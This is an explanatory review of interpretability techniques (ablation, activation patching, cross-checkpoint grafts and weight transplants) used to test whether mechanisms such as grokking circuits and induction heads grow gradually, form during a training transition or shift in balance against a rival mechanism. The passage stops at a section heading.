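# Ablating and patching candidate mechanisms in checkpoints before and after a training transition

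## The question and the interventions used to answer it

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a complete model that they can run on any test, and plotting the test scores against training time gives a behavioural curve. Some of these curves rise slowly, while others stay flat for a long time and then climb within a small part of the training run. Researchers call that part a phase change or transition.

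The curve records only the network's outputs, so a sudden climb has several possible explanations. The mechanism behind the ability may have been growing for a long time while still too weak to affect the score. It may have formed during the transition itself. Or it may have existed early on alongside a rival mechanism that produced other answers, and the score climbed when it became the stronger of the two. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model before and after the jump. This is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

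Researchers usually start with a mature checkpoint, one from well after the transition and usually the last, and identify the parts of the model that produce the ability, called the candidate mechanism. They then remove, isolate or transplant the same parts in checkpoints from before the transition. Because this procedure starts from the mature model, it finds only early forms of mechanisms that survive to the end. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found internal causes of early errors in small language models that an analysis of the final checkpoint alone would largely have missed.

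### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments use transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of component read from the residual stream and add their output back to it (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). An attention head moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each component's output is a separate term in a sum, an experimenter can replace that term and let the rest of the model run as normal.

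At the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits in the same prediction equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so it measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly, as the smallest part of the model's computational graph that is faithful to the behaviour, meaning that an experimenter can corrupt everything outside the circuit without changing what the model does on the task. Such circuits often contain under 5% of the model's connections. More than one circuit can meet this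 definition. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation, which is a good reason to keep calling a circuit a "candidate" mechanism.

### Three recurring test cases

The first case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer unseen examples correctly only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

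They also worked out the algorithm in the finished network, which makes this the best understood of the three cases. It treats addition as rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding matrix maps each input number to sines and cosines, sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb), at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them through the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
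3. The output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) for every possible answer c. This quantity is largest when c is the correct sum.
4. The model adds the results for the different frequencies. The waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

The main network in the study relied on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. These are the candidate mechanism in the tests on earlier checkpoints.

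Induction heads are the second case. An induction head continues repeated patterns by raising the probability of [B] after a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A]. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) attribute this to two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the previous token into each position. The later head, the induction head proper, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. In every language model they studied with more than one layer, these heads formed early in training, during a short phase in which the model also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this improvement using the loss (the penalty for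 poor prediction) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The phase appears as a bump in the training loss. In small models, ablation also showed that the heads were responsible for much of the gain, but the evidence for large models with MLPs was mainly correlational.

The third case is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", which has occurred only once so far, whereas "John" has occurred twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs the task with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some of them move candidate names towards the output, and some suppress the repeated name. The usual score is the logit difference:

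logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Forced-choice accuracy is a coarser score, the share of prompts on which the difference is positive, and a model that guesses between the two names scores one half. Dahiya and Blondin report that accuracy on IOI starts near one half in training, falls clearly below it, and then climbs to nearly perfect, which is hard to explain by a single mechanism that only strengthens.

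### Where the checkpoints come from

Small networks such as the modular-addition transformer take little compute to train, so researchers train their own and save as many checkpoints as they want. For language models, they mostly use public suites of checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the most widely used suite, whose models were all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, after about 300 billion tokens of training.

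The spacing between checkpoints limits what can be concluded about how abruptly a mechanism forms. A training step in Pythia covers about 2.1 million tokens, and Tigges and colleagues cite earlier findings that induction heads appear after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, or between about steps 950 and 2,400. Pythia has checkpoints in that range only at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a mechanism that took several hundred steps to form would look instantaneous. For finer resolution, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the period of interest.

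OLMo, another open family of language models, also comes with intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can use it to check whether a result is specific to Pythia. Its checkpoint coverage has been less even than Pythia's, however. Tigges and colleagues left it out in 2024 because checkpoints were missing at the time. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) includes OLMo among its three model families but still notes limited availability of the earliest checkpoints, which often matter most because the transitions in question tend to come early.

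### Removing a component, and removing everything else

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The experimenter runs a checkpoint on a set of test inputs and records the score, then runs it again while replacing one component's output with a fixed or unrelated value, and compares. For a component c at checkpoint t:

ablation effect(c, t) = score of the intact model at t − score of the model at t with c ablated

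The score can be any measure on which higher is better; for a loss, the sign is reversed. A positive effect means the component was helping, and a negative effect means the model does better without it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input, and a poor choice can create or hide an effect.

In the final checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head with its average. The logit difference on IOI fell from 3.790 to 1.131, an ablation effect of 2.659. This removed 70% of the model's preference for the correct name, yet forced-choice accuracy was still 0.777, because accuracy counts any preference for the correct name, however small. The head therefore looks dominant when scored by logit difference but merely useful when scored by accuracy. They had picked this head because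 ablating it caused the largest drop of any head, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

To follow a mechanism through training, researchers repeat the calculation at each checkpoint with the same components, called a frozen component set. Choosing new components at every checkpoint would be unreliable because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, circuits found while the model still performs the task badly are generally not meaningful. The weakness of a frozen set is that a component can change its function during training while the behaviour persists (role drift).

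The isolation test ablates everything except the candidate mechanism and measures what the mechanism achieves alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets the output of all components outside a chosen subset to zero and checks whether the subset reproduces the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues use a less disruptive version, in which the connections outside the circuit carry activations from a different sentence instead of zeros. They look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance.

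Nanda and colleagues turned both tests into measures they could track through training. For excluded loss, the ablation, they remove the key frequencies from the logits and measure the loss on the training data. For restricted loss, the isolation test, they remove every other frequency, keeping only a constant and the algorithm's terms. The two tests agreed in the finished network. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Because both measures filter only the model's final logits, they separate the algorithm's contribution to the answer from that of other computations but don't show which heads or neurons were responsible at a given checkpoint.

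The two tests can also give conflicting results. Ablating a sufficient mechanism may have only a weak effect, because another part of the model performs the same function. A necessary mechanism may also do nothing on its own, because the isolation test has removed inputs it needs.

### Patching between two inputs

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes, including information unrelated to the behaviour under study. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two inputs that differ in one relevant respect. For IOI, the clean input can be the sentence above, and the corrupted input can replace "John gave" with "Mary gave", which makes "John" the correct answer. The experimenter runs the model on both inputs,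 then again on one of them while overwriting a chosen activation with its value from the run on the other input.

The direction of copying determines whether patching tests sufficiency or necessity. In denoising, the experimenter copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model again prefers "Mary", the activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the preference for "Mary" collapses, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. Both results depend on the chosen pair of inputs. Patching will not detect a component that handles what both sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

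Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the asymmetry with an imaginary component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the output. If either one is enough, noising only one does nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the output. Real models contain both arrangements. Induction relies on two heads in series, and IOI circuits contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail.

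In this serial arrangement, an early checkpoint may contain A before B has formed. C then produces nothing even on the clean input, so neither noising nor denoising A can change the score, and both interventions give the same result as if the whole mechanism were absent. To detect A, the experimenter has to supply B from elsewhere, most obviously from a later checkpoint.

### Moving parts between checkpoints

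In cross-checkpoint patching, the two runs come from different checkpoints and the input usually stays the same. Dahiya and Blondin call this an activation graft. They run the mature model on a prompt, save the output of one head, and insert it at the same place in the early model, which then completes its computation. A better score means that the early model lacked this output and its later layers could already use it.

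A poor result is harder to interpret. The inserted activation may be useless, or the later layers of the early model may not be adapted to signals from another checkpoint. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this in a study of carrying in arithmetic. The experiment takes a model's earlier layers (the writer) and later layers (the reader) each from one of two checkpoints, one saved after supervised fine-tuning and one after further training, and tests all four combinations. For each combination, it measures the effect of inserting states from a problem with the opposite carry, relative to inserting states from the same problem. Inserting states from the same problem also crosses checkpoints but adds no new information, so any damage it does comes from the crossing. The experiment covered only 15 pairs of problems,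 so its design is more useful here than its results.

A weight transplant copies a component's parameters, rather than its activations, into the early model. The model then runs normally, and the component computes its output from the inputs the early model supplies. A graft therefore tests whether the component's mature output would help, while a transplant tests whether what the component has learned would help with those inputs. If a graft helps but a transplant does not, the component probably depends on earlier layers that have not yet developed.

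Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give another reason to move parameters. A component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from elsewhere, even if training wrote the ability into other components. Their experiments compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, but the operation is the same as between two checkpoints. So is the way of measuring the result, as the share of the gap that the transplant closes:

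share of gap closed = (score of early model with mature part − score of early model) / (score of mature model − score of early model)

Zero means the transplant changed nothing, and one means it brought the early model up to the mature level. Values can also be negative. Sun and colleagues score the similarity between an internal state and a direction associated with following instructions, while Dahiya and Blondin score the logit difference, so their percentages are not comparable. They also copy different parameters for each head. Dahiya and Blondin copy the query, key, value and output matrices and the head's own biases. Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output matrices, because in some models several heads share the key and value matrices.

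The transplant and the graft both need a comparison with parts that should not matter, because anything taken from a later model might improve an earlier one. For the transplant, Dahiya and Blondin copied eight randomly chosen heads instead of the selected one. For the graft, they used a head whose output was similar in magnitude to the selected head's.

All of these interventions act on saved checkpoints without changing training. They can show which parts were working at a given moment, but not why one part formed before another, a limitation that Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge. Clamping goes further by holding chosen activations or attention patterns at fixed values throughout training, so that the experimenter can observe whether, and when, the ability still appears.

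### What each view predicts

The table shows what the three views imply for an early checkpoint. These idealised predictions assume that researchers have identified the candidate mechanism correctly, that its components keep their roles, and that the interventions do no incidental damage. The table also presents each view in its pure form, which real cases seldom match. For example, Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual amplification of one mechanism followed by the removal of another, and Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip in IOI to an imbalance between two computations that develop at different times. The rival in the last column is a mechanism that favours wrong answers and is stronger than the candidate before the transition.

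| Intervention at an early checkpoint | Gradual growth | New construction | Shift of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the candidate mechanism | Small positive effect, growing from one checkpoint to the next before the score jumps | No effect until the transition | Clear positive effect, although the model's answers are still mostly wrong |
| Ablating the rival | No rival to ablate | No rival to ablate | Negative effect: the score improves at once |
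| Isolation test on the candidate mechanism | Better than chance, and rising steadily | Chance | Close to the mature score, and well above the intact early model |
| Noising (corrupted activation into clean run) | Small drop in the score | No change | Drop for the candidate's components, gain for the rival's |
| Denoising (clean activation into corrupted run) | Partial restoration of the clean answer | No restoration | Candidate's components favour the clean answer, the rival's oppose it |
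| Cross-checkpoint patching with one mature activation | Partial gain, since later layers can already use it | No gain if the parts that should use it are missing | Large gain if it strengthens the candidate or weakens the rival |
| Weight transplant of one mature component | Partial gain | No gain, unless this was the only part missing | Large gain, possibly enough to reverse the preference |

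## The case that the mechanism grows gradually before the jump

If the mechanism grows gradually, ablating it should do more damage at each successive checkpoint and isolating it should give better answers, both while the test score is still flat. The best evidence for this comes from the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues. They understood the finished network well enough to remove or isolate its whole algorithm at every checkpoint, rather than just a single head or layer.

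### The network and its algorithm

The network's single layer has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces 113 logits at the last position, one for each possible answer. The training set contains about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), updating its parameters once per epoch.

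They also used weight decay, with a strength of 1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each update, so a parameter stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it up. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, the networks did not grok at all, and with weaker weight decay they took much longer to do so.

By the end of its MLP, the finished network has computed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each of the five key frequencies. The score for an answer c then follows from one more identity:

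cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output matrices can store, so the last step needs only to multiply by these numbers and add. Each of the five key frequencies contributes two waves in a+b to the logits, so the algorithm uses ten waves in total.

Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of terms cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in the finished network's logits. Keeping only the ten matching directions in the MLP's output halved the loss, while removing just those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results leave little doubt about what the mature mechanism is, but they don't show when it formed.

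### Computing restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, while excluded loss removes only those and is measured on the training pairs. Both take the same steps at every checkpoint:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs. For each possible answer c, this gives a 113 × 113 table of logits, with a row for each a and a column for each b.
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites each table exactly as a sum of waves in a and b.
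3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies, and set all the others to zero. For excluded loss, set the key-frequency waves to zero and keep the rest.
4. Add the remaining waves back together, convert the logits into probabilities and compute the loss.

Restricted loss falls as the algorithm becomes able to produce correct answers on its own, and excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for the training pairs.

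The method assumes that memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. This is reasonable because a memorised answer is a score for one particular pair, so it appears in the table as an isolated spike, and a Fourier transform spreads a spike evenly over all frequencies. Deleting a few frequencies therefore barely changes a memorised answer, but it completely removes an algorithm that consists of only those frequencies.

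Suppose a network is trained to add a and b modulo 5. It uses the single frequency w = 2π/5 and adds 2cos(w(a+b−c)) to the score of each answer c. For the pair (1, 2), which it has not seen in training, the right answer is 3. Suppose also that memorising other pairs has left a stray score of 4 on the answer 0 for this pair, and no other stray scores.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
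| Score from the algorithm | −1.62 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Stray score | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full logits | 2.38 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Restricted logits | −1.14 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 |

The full network wrongly answers 0, with a loss of 1.10 on this pair. Restriction keeps only the constant and two waves, which are 3 of the 25 components of a 5 × 5 table. This keeps all of the algorithm's score but reduces the stray score to 3/25 of its original value, or 0.48. The restricted network correctly answers 3, with a loss of 0.45.

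For excluded loss, suppose instead that (1, 2) is a training pair and that the network has memorised it, with a score of 4 on the right answer. Removing the two waves deletes the algorithm's score and 2/25 of the memorised one. This leaves a score of 3.68 on the answer 3 and zero on the others, for a loss of 0.10. If weight decay later erases the memorised score, the intact network still answers correctly, but removing the two waves now leaves every answer with a score of zero, and the loss is 1.61. Excluded loss can therefore rise sharply while the network's answers on the training pairs stay the same.

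### Three phases of grokking

On the basis of these curves, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls with the training loss | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

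During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs just as well without the key frequencies, so it is not yet using them. During circuit formation, removing these frequencies worsens the fit more and more, even though the intact network's training loss stays flat. The network gradually shifts from memory to the algorithm to produce the same answers. This shift continues for 8,000 epochs with no visible change in the test loss.

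Loss on training pairs can provide evidence of a general mechanism because a wave in a+b has the same value for every pair with the same sum. It therefore contributes equally to the scores of training pairs and unseen pairs with that sum. The rise in excluded loss, which began long before the jump, is thus evidence that something general was forming.

The algorithm favours the right answer on every pair, but the memorised score does so only on training pairs and adds what amounts to noise on unseen ones. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so test accuracy doesn't rise until cleanup shrinks the noise enough for the algorithm to outweigh it. In the example above, the stray score only has to shrink from 4 to 3.6 for the answer to change from wrong to right. If thousands of unseen pairs change in this way at around the same time, accuracy jumps, although nothing inside the network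 has changed abruptly.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the memorised solution to weight decay. In their account, once the algorithm can handle the training pairs, the memorised solution is redundant but still adds to the weight penalty, so weight decay removes it. The sum of the squared weights is consistent with this, falling smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Because the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two solutions, the same experiment also supports the view that transitions shift the balance between solutions.

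The restricted loss curve complicates the gradual view. It starts to fall before the test loss does, but it also bends when the test loss starts to drop, and it keeps falling throughout cleanup. Restriction filters out most of the memorised noise, so cleanup alone is unlikely to explain all of this improvement, and the algorithm was probably still getting stronger during the jump. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the mechanism was well under way before the transition, but not that it was finished.

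### The same tests on group operations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) repeated the analysis on a broader class of tasks, which helps show whether the findings are specific to addition. Each task is based on a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as addition modulo 113. The paper's main example is the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must name the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as both together. It has only embeddings and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, with no attention. Training used 40% of the pairs and ran for 250,000 epochs, again with a weight decay of 1.

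The network's algorithm generalises the one for modular addition. It uses a representation ρ, which maps each rearrangement to a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their rearrangements. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab), then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. When c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, each frequency gives a representation made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, so choosing key frequencies is a special case of choosing key representations.

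The finished S5 network used two representations. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and the "standard" representation assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Ablating the standard part of ρ(ab) in the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while ablating the sign part raised it only to 0.0009.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases on a much longer timescale: memorisation until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000, and cleanup until 120,000. Excluded loss again rose during circuit formation while training and test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss was slower to respond, and they describe it as having started to fall by the end of that phase. For much of circuit formation, the evidence that a general mechanism was forming therefore comes mainly from the ablation, and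 the isolation test adds little.

The sign representation appeared at around epoch 250 and the standard representation at around epoch 50,000. The sign representation can't solve the task alone, because it only narrows the 120 possible answers down to 60. Restricted loss probably stayed high for so long because the standard representation, which can identify the answer, did not exist for the first half of the phase. Each representation appeared suddenly, and at roughly the same time in the input and output matrices.

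The important part of the mechanism formed tens of thousands of epochs before the jump, as the gradual view requires. But it seems to have formed in a sudden step that did not show in the test score, so I would not call its growth strictly gradual. A run with a different random seed looks similar. The test loss dropped, levelled off while a third representation formed at around epoch 100,000, and then dropped again.

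### Two-hop reasoning

Restricted and excluded loss are possible for arithmetic on groups because it has an exact solution, but most tasks don't have one. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to ordinary language, where the experimenter has to trace the mechanism through the network's internal states. The network learns single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and has to answer questions that chain two of them, such as when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the "bridge entity", which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

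The facts were synthetic, with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. The network, an eight-layer transformer, saw all the single facts in training but only some of the chained ones. In one typical run, it fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, by which point its accuracy on unseen chained questions had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as many steps.

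To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of noising. They replaced one word of a question so that the answer changed, ran the network on the altered question, copied a single internal state from that run into the run on the original question, and counted how often the prediction changed. They did this at checkpoints throughout grokking, on 300 chained questions from the training set. Because the network answered these questions correctly the whole time, any change in the results reflects how it reached the answers rather than its accuracy.

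In the mature network, the lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity in layer 5, at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The upper layers combine it with the second relation ("born in") and look up the second fact. The two halves have different histories:

- The bridge entity was already prominent in layer 5 when grokking began, and stayed so throughout. Wang and colleagues established this with the logit lens, which converts an internal state directly into scores for words, as if it were the final layer.
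- Changing that same state had very little effect on the answer before grokking. The effect then grew substantially.

They conclude that the network at first memorised most chained questions as wholes and gradually built the second lookup in its upper layers. An early checkpoint therefore contained the first half of the mechanism but didn't use it much. Whether that half counts as an early form of the mechanism is a separate question.

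The strengthening link from the bridge entity to the answer is good evidence that the mechanism grew, but weaker evidence that it grew before accuracy improved, because accuracy on unseen questions was rising during the same long stretch. In modular addition, excluded loss changed thousands of epochs before the test score did, but no comparable lead is clear here.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, go further and argue that grokking adds no new way of reasoning. They used the same kind of task, but with a transformer that reuses the same parameters at successive layers, so a fact stored once can be used in either lookup. They showed the network 5% of the facts only individually, never as part of a chain. The network fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers came to recover the right bridge entity for questions that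 chained these facts. It then learned to use the bridge entity to answer them by about a million steps.

He and colleagues trained a second network with additional chained questions, so that each of the set-aside facts appeared in both positions. This network learned to answer correctly within 300,000 steps, without the long delay, and every correct test answer passed through the right bridge entity. They infer that the network builds the reasoning path early, for facts that often appear in chains, and that grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to it.

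If this is right, the jump on rarely chained facts reflects the wider use of an existing mechanism. But the evidence is weaker than their description of the inference paths as "identical" suggests. Their central comparison is between two networks trained on different data, whereas a direct test would compare an early and a late checkpoint of the same network. They identified the paths with the logit lens alone, so two networks count as following the same path if the bridge entity is readable in both, even if the networks use it differently. They also restrict their conclusions to transformers that share parameters between layers.

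In the same experiments, He and colleagues gave a third network extra chained questions in which the set-aside facts appeared only in the second position. Its test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but its correct answers did not go through the bridge entity. When the researchers later taught it new facts, it memorised them but could not chain them. A delayed jump in accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the expected mechanism caused it, which is a reason to run the internal tests even when the curve looks familiar.

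### The objection from hindsight

The main objection to the modular-addition result is that Nanda and colleagues took their five frequencies, out of 56 possible ones, from the finished network. Restricted and excluded loss therefore track only the frequencies the network ended up using. Earlier in training, it might have used several others that it later dropped, and neither measure would count that as progress.

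Chughtai and colleagues report that small networks trained on S5 sometimes learned the sign representation early and discarded it late in training, apparently freeing capacity for another that generalised better. A measure based on the finished network would have missed the sign representation. The same researchers trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seed and found that the number and choice of representations varied, so nobody could have listed the key representations of a given run in advance.

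A mechanism can also be only partly finished at the jump. Truong (2026) reports in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that in modular arithmetic the embeddings keep compressing for tens of thousands of steps after the network has generalised. At the moment of grokking, their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, was 3 to 5 times its eventual value in an MLP and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. Someone who picked the key frequencies right after the jump might therefore pick too many. Nanda and colleagues probably avoided this problem, because they trained for 26,000 epochs after cleanup ended.

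I don't think this objection overturns the main finding. If removing five particular frequencies at epoch 5,000 makes the network worse on its training pairs, then the network was using them at that point, however the experimenters chose them. Hindsight guarantees that the chosen frequencies will look strong at the end of training, but not that they start to matter thousands of epochs before the test loss changes. The objection does mean that these measures can't be used to predict a transition, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance when one will occur. It also means that the measures give an incomplete picture of the early network.

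A measure that did not need the finished network would be a better reply. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposed one called the Frequency Synchronization Degree (FSD), which he described as requiring no prior knowledge of the circuit. It works on the neurons of an MLP layer. For each neuron, he averages the activation over all pairs with the same sum and finds the frequency that dominates the result. He then takes the most common dominant frequency and computes

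FSD = (share of neurons with that frequency − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is one divided by the number of possible frequencies. A value of 0 means that the neurons are spread evenly over the frequencies, and 1 means that they all agree.

In the original results, FSD reached 0.80 between 500 and 3,000 steps before grokking in nine networks trained on modular addition, with a mean lead of 1,722 steps. Two details make this evidence less convincing. Sivasankar saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, so the two shortest leads amount to a single checkpoint each. He also dates the main run's first crossing of 0.80 to step 1,500, even though he reports an FSD of 0.84 at step 1,000.

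Sivasankar has since replaced the paper with a much more cautious version, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*. He withdraws the claim that synchronisation causes grokking, because his experiment changed the weight decay, not the synchronisation itself. He also withdraws the claim that FSD is the earliest available predictor. He drops the addition results, saying he no longer relies on them, so the lead of 1,722 steps should not count as evidence for the gradual view.

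The new version studies modular multiplication, with 20 networks for each of three primes and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The structure now counts as visible once FSD reaches 0.50 and stays there for 500 steps. On average, this happened 1,960 steps before grokking for the prime 59, 1,237 for 97 and 405 for 113. For 59 and 97, it nearly always happened on the plateau between memorising the training data and generalising. For 113, it happened on the plateau in only 12 of the 20 networks, and at or after grokking in 7.

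These leads are real but are weaker evidence than they seem. Across all the tasks in the new version, including several groups, 179 networks grokked. Every one memorised its training data first, and memorisation usually preceded grokking by more than the rise in FSD did. As Sivasankar points out, anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. The time at which FSD rose was also only weakly correlated with when a network grokked (rank correlation 0.18).

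FSD avoids choosing the winning frequencies in hindsight, but it still depends on knowing what kind of algorithm to expect. To find a dominant frequency, the experimenter has to put the possible answers in some order. For multiplication, the right order lists the numbers as successive powers of a suitable base, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions in the list, counting from zero. In 59 of the 60 networks, the structure became visible earlier with this order than with the others, which often revealed it only after the network had generalised.

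FSD's greatest weakness as a reply is that it involves no intervention. It detects agreement between neurons, which can agree without contributing much to the answer. In one of the earlier addition networks, Sivasankar ablated the layer that FSD measures, and accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points, compared with at least 88 for each of the other components. The structure may therefore have accompanied the main computation without performing it. Restricted and excluded loss rely on hindsight, but they measure effects on the network's answers, so for now they are better evidence that a working mechanism existed before the jump.

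## The case that the mechanism is built during the transition

In modular addition, the network was already relying on its algorithm thousands of epochs before the test score rose. Other mechanisms seem to be built during the transition, meaning that they start to affect the model's answers when the transition starts rather than long before. They still form gradually, because training changes a network in small steps.

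### The phase change in language models

Induction heads are the standard example. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run for each. In models with more than one layer, they found abrupt changes in three measurements during the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training:

- The in-context learning score, the gap between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. It was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 afterwards, and it stayed there for the rest of training. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.)
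- The prefix-matching score of each head. The researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens and then the same sequence again. For each repeated token, they measured how much of a head's attention went to whatever had followed that token the first time. Heads that do this well appeared abruptly within the window.
- The training loss, which fell more steeply for a short time. This bump is the only part of the loss curve that is not convex.

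The prefix-matching score is the most useful of these measures for determining when the mechanism forms, because it depends only on where a head attends, not on how well the model predicts ordinary text. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no bump in the loss curve and never developed much in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions also look like what induction heads would produce. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies whatever followed the last occurrence of a word would explain this new error, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

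Olsson and colleagues also tried to move the transition. They changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer depends on an earlier head for information about the previous token. Instead, each head's key (the vector it uses to decide whether a position is worth attending to) mixes in the key of the previous position:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The network learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. So the transition moved when the researchers supplied the information the induction head had been missing. This fits the construction view well but doesn't rule out gradual growth, since a mechanism that is easier to learn might also grow faster.

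Timing depends on the data as well as the architecture. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer.

### What the induction-head ablations cover

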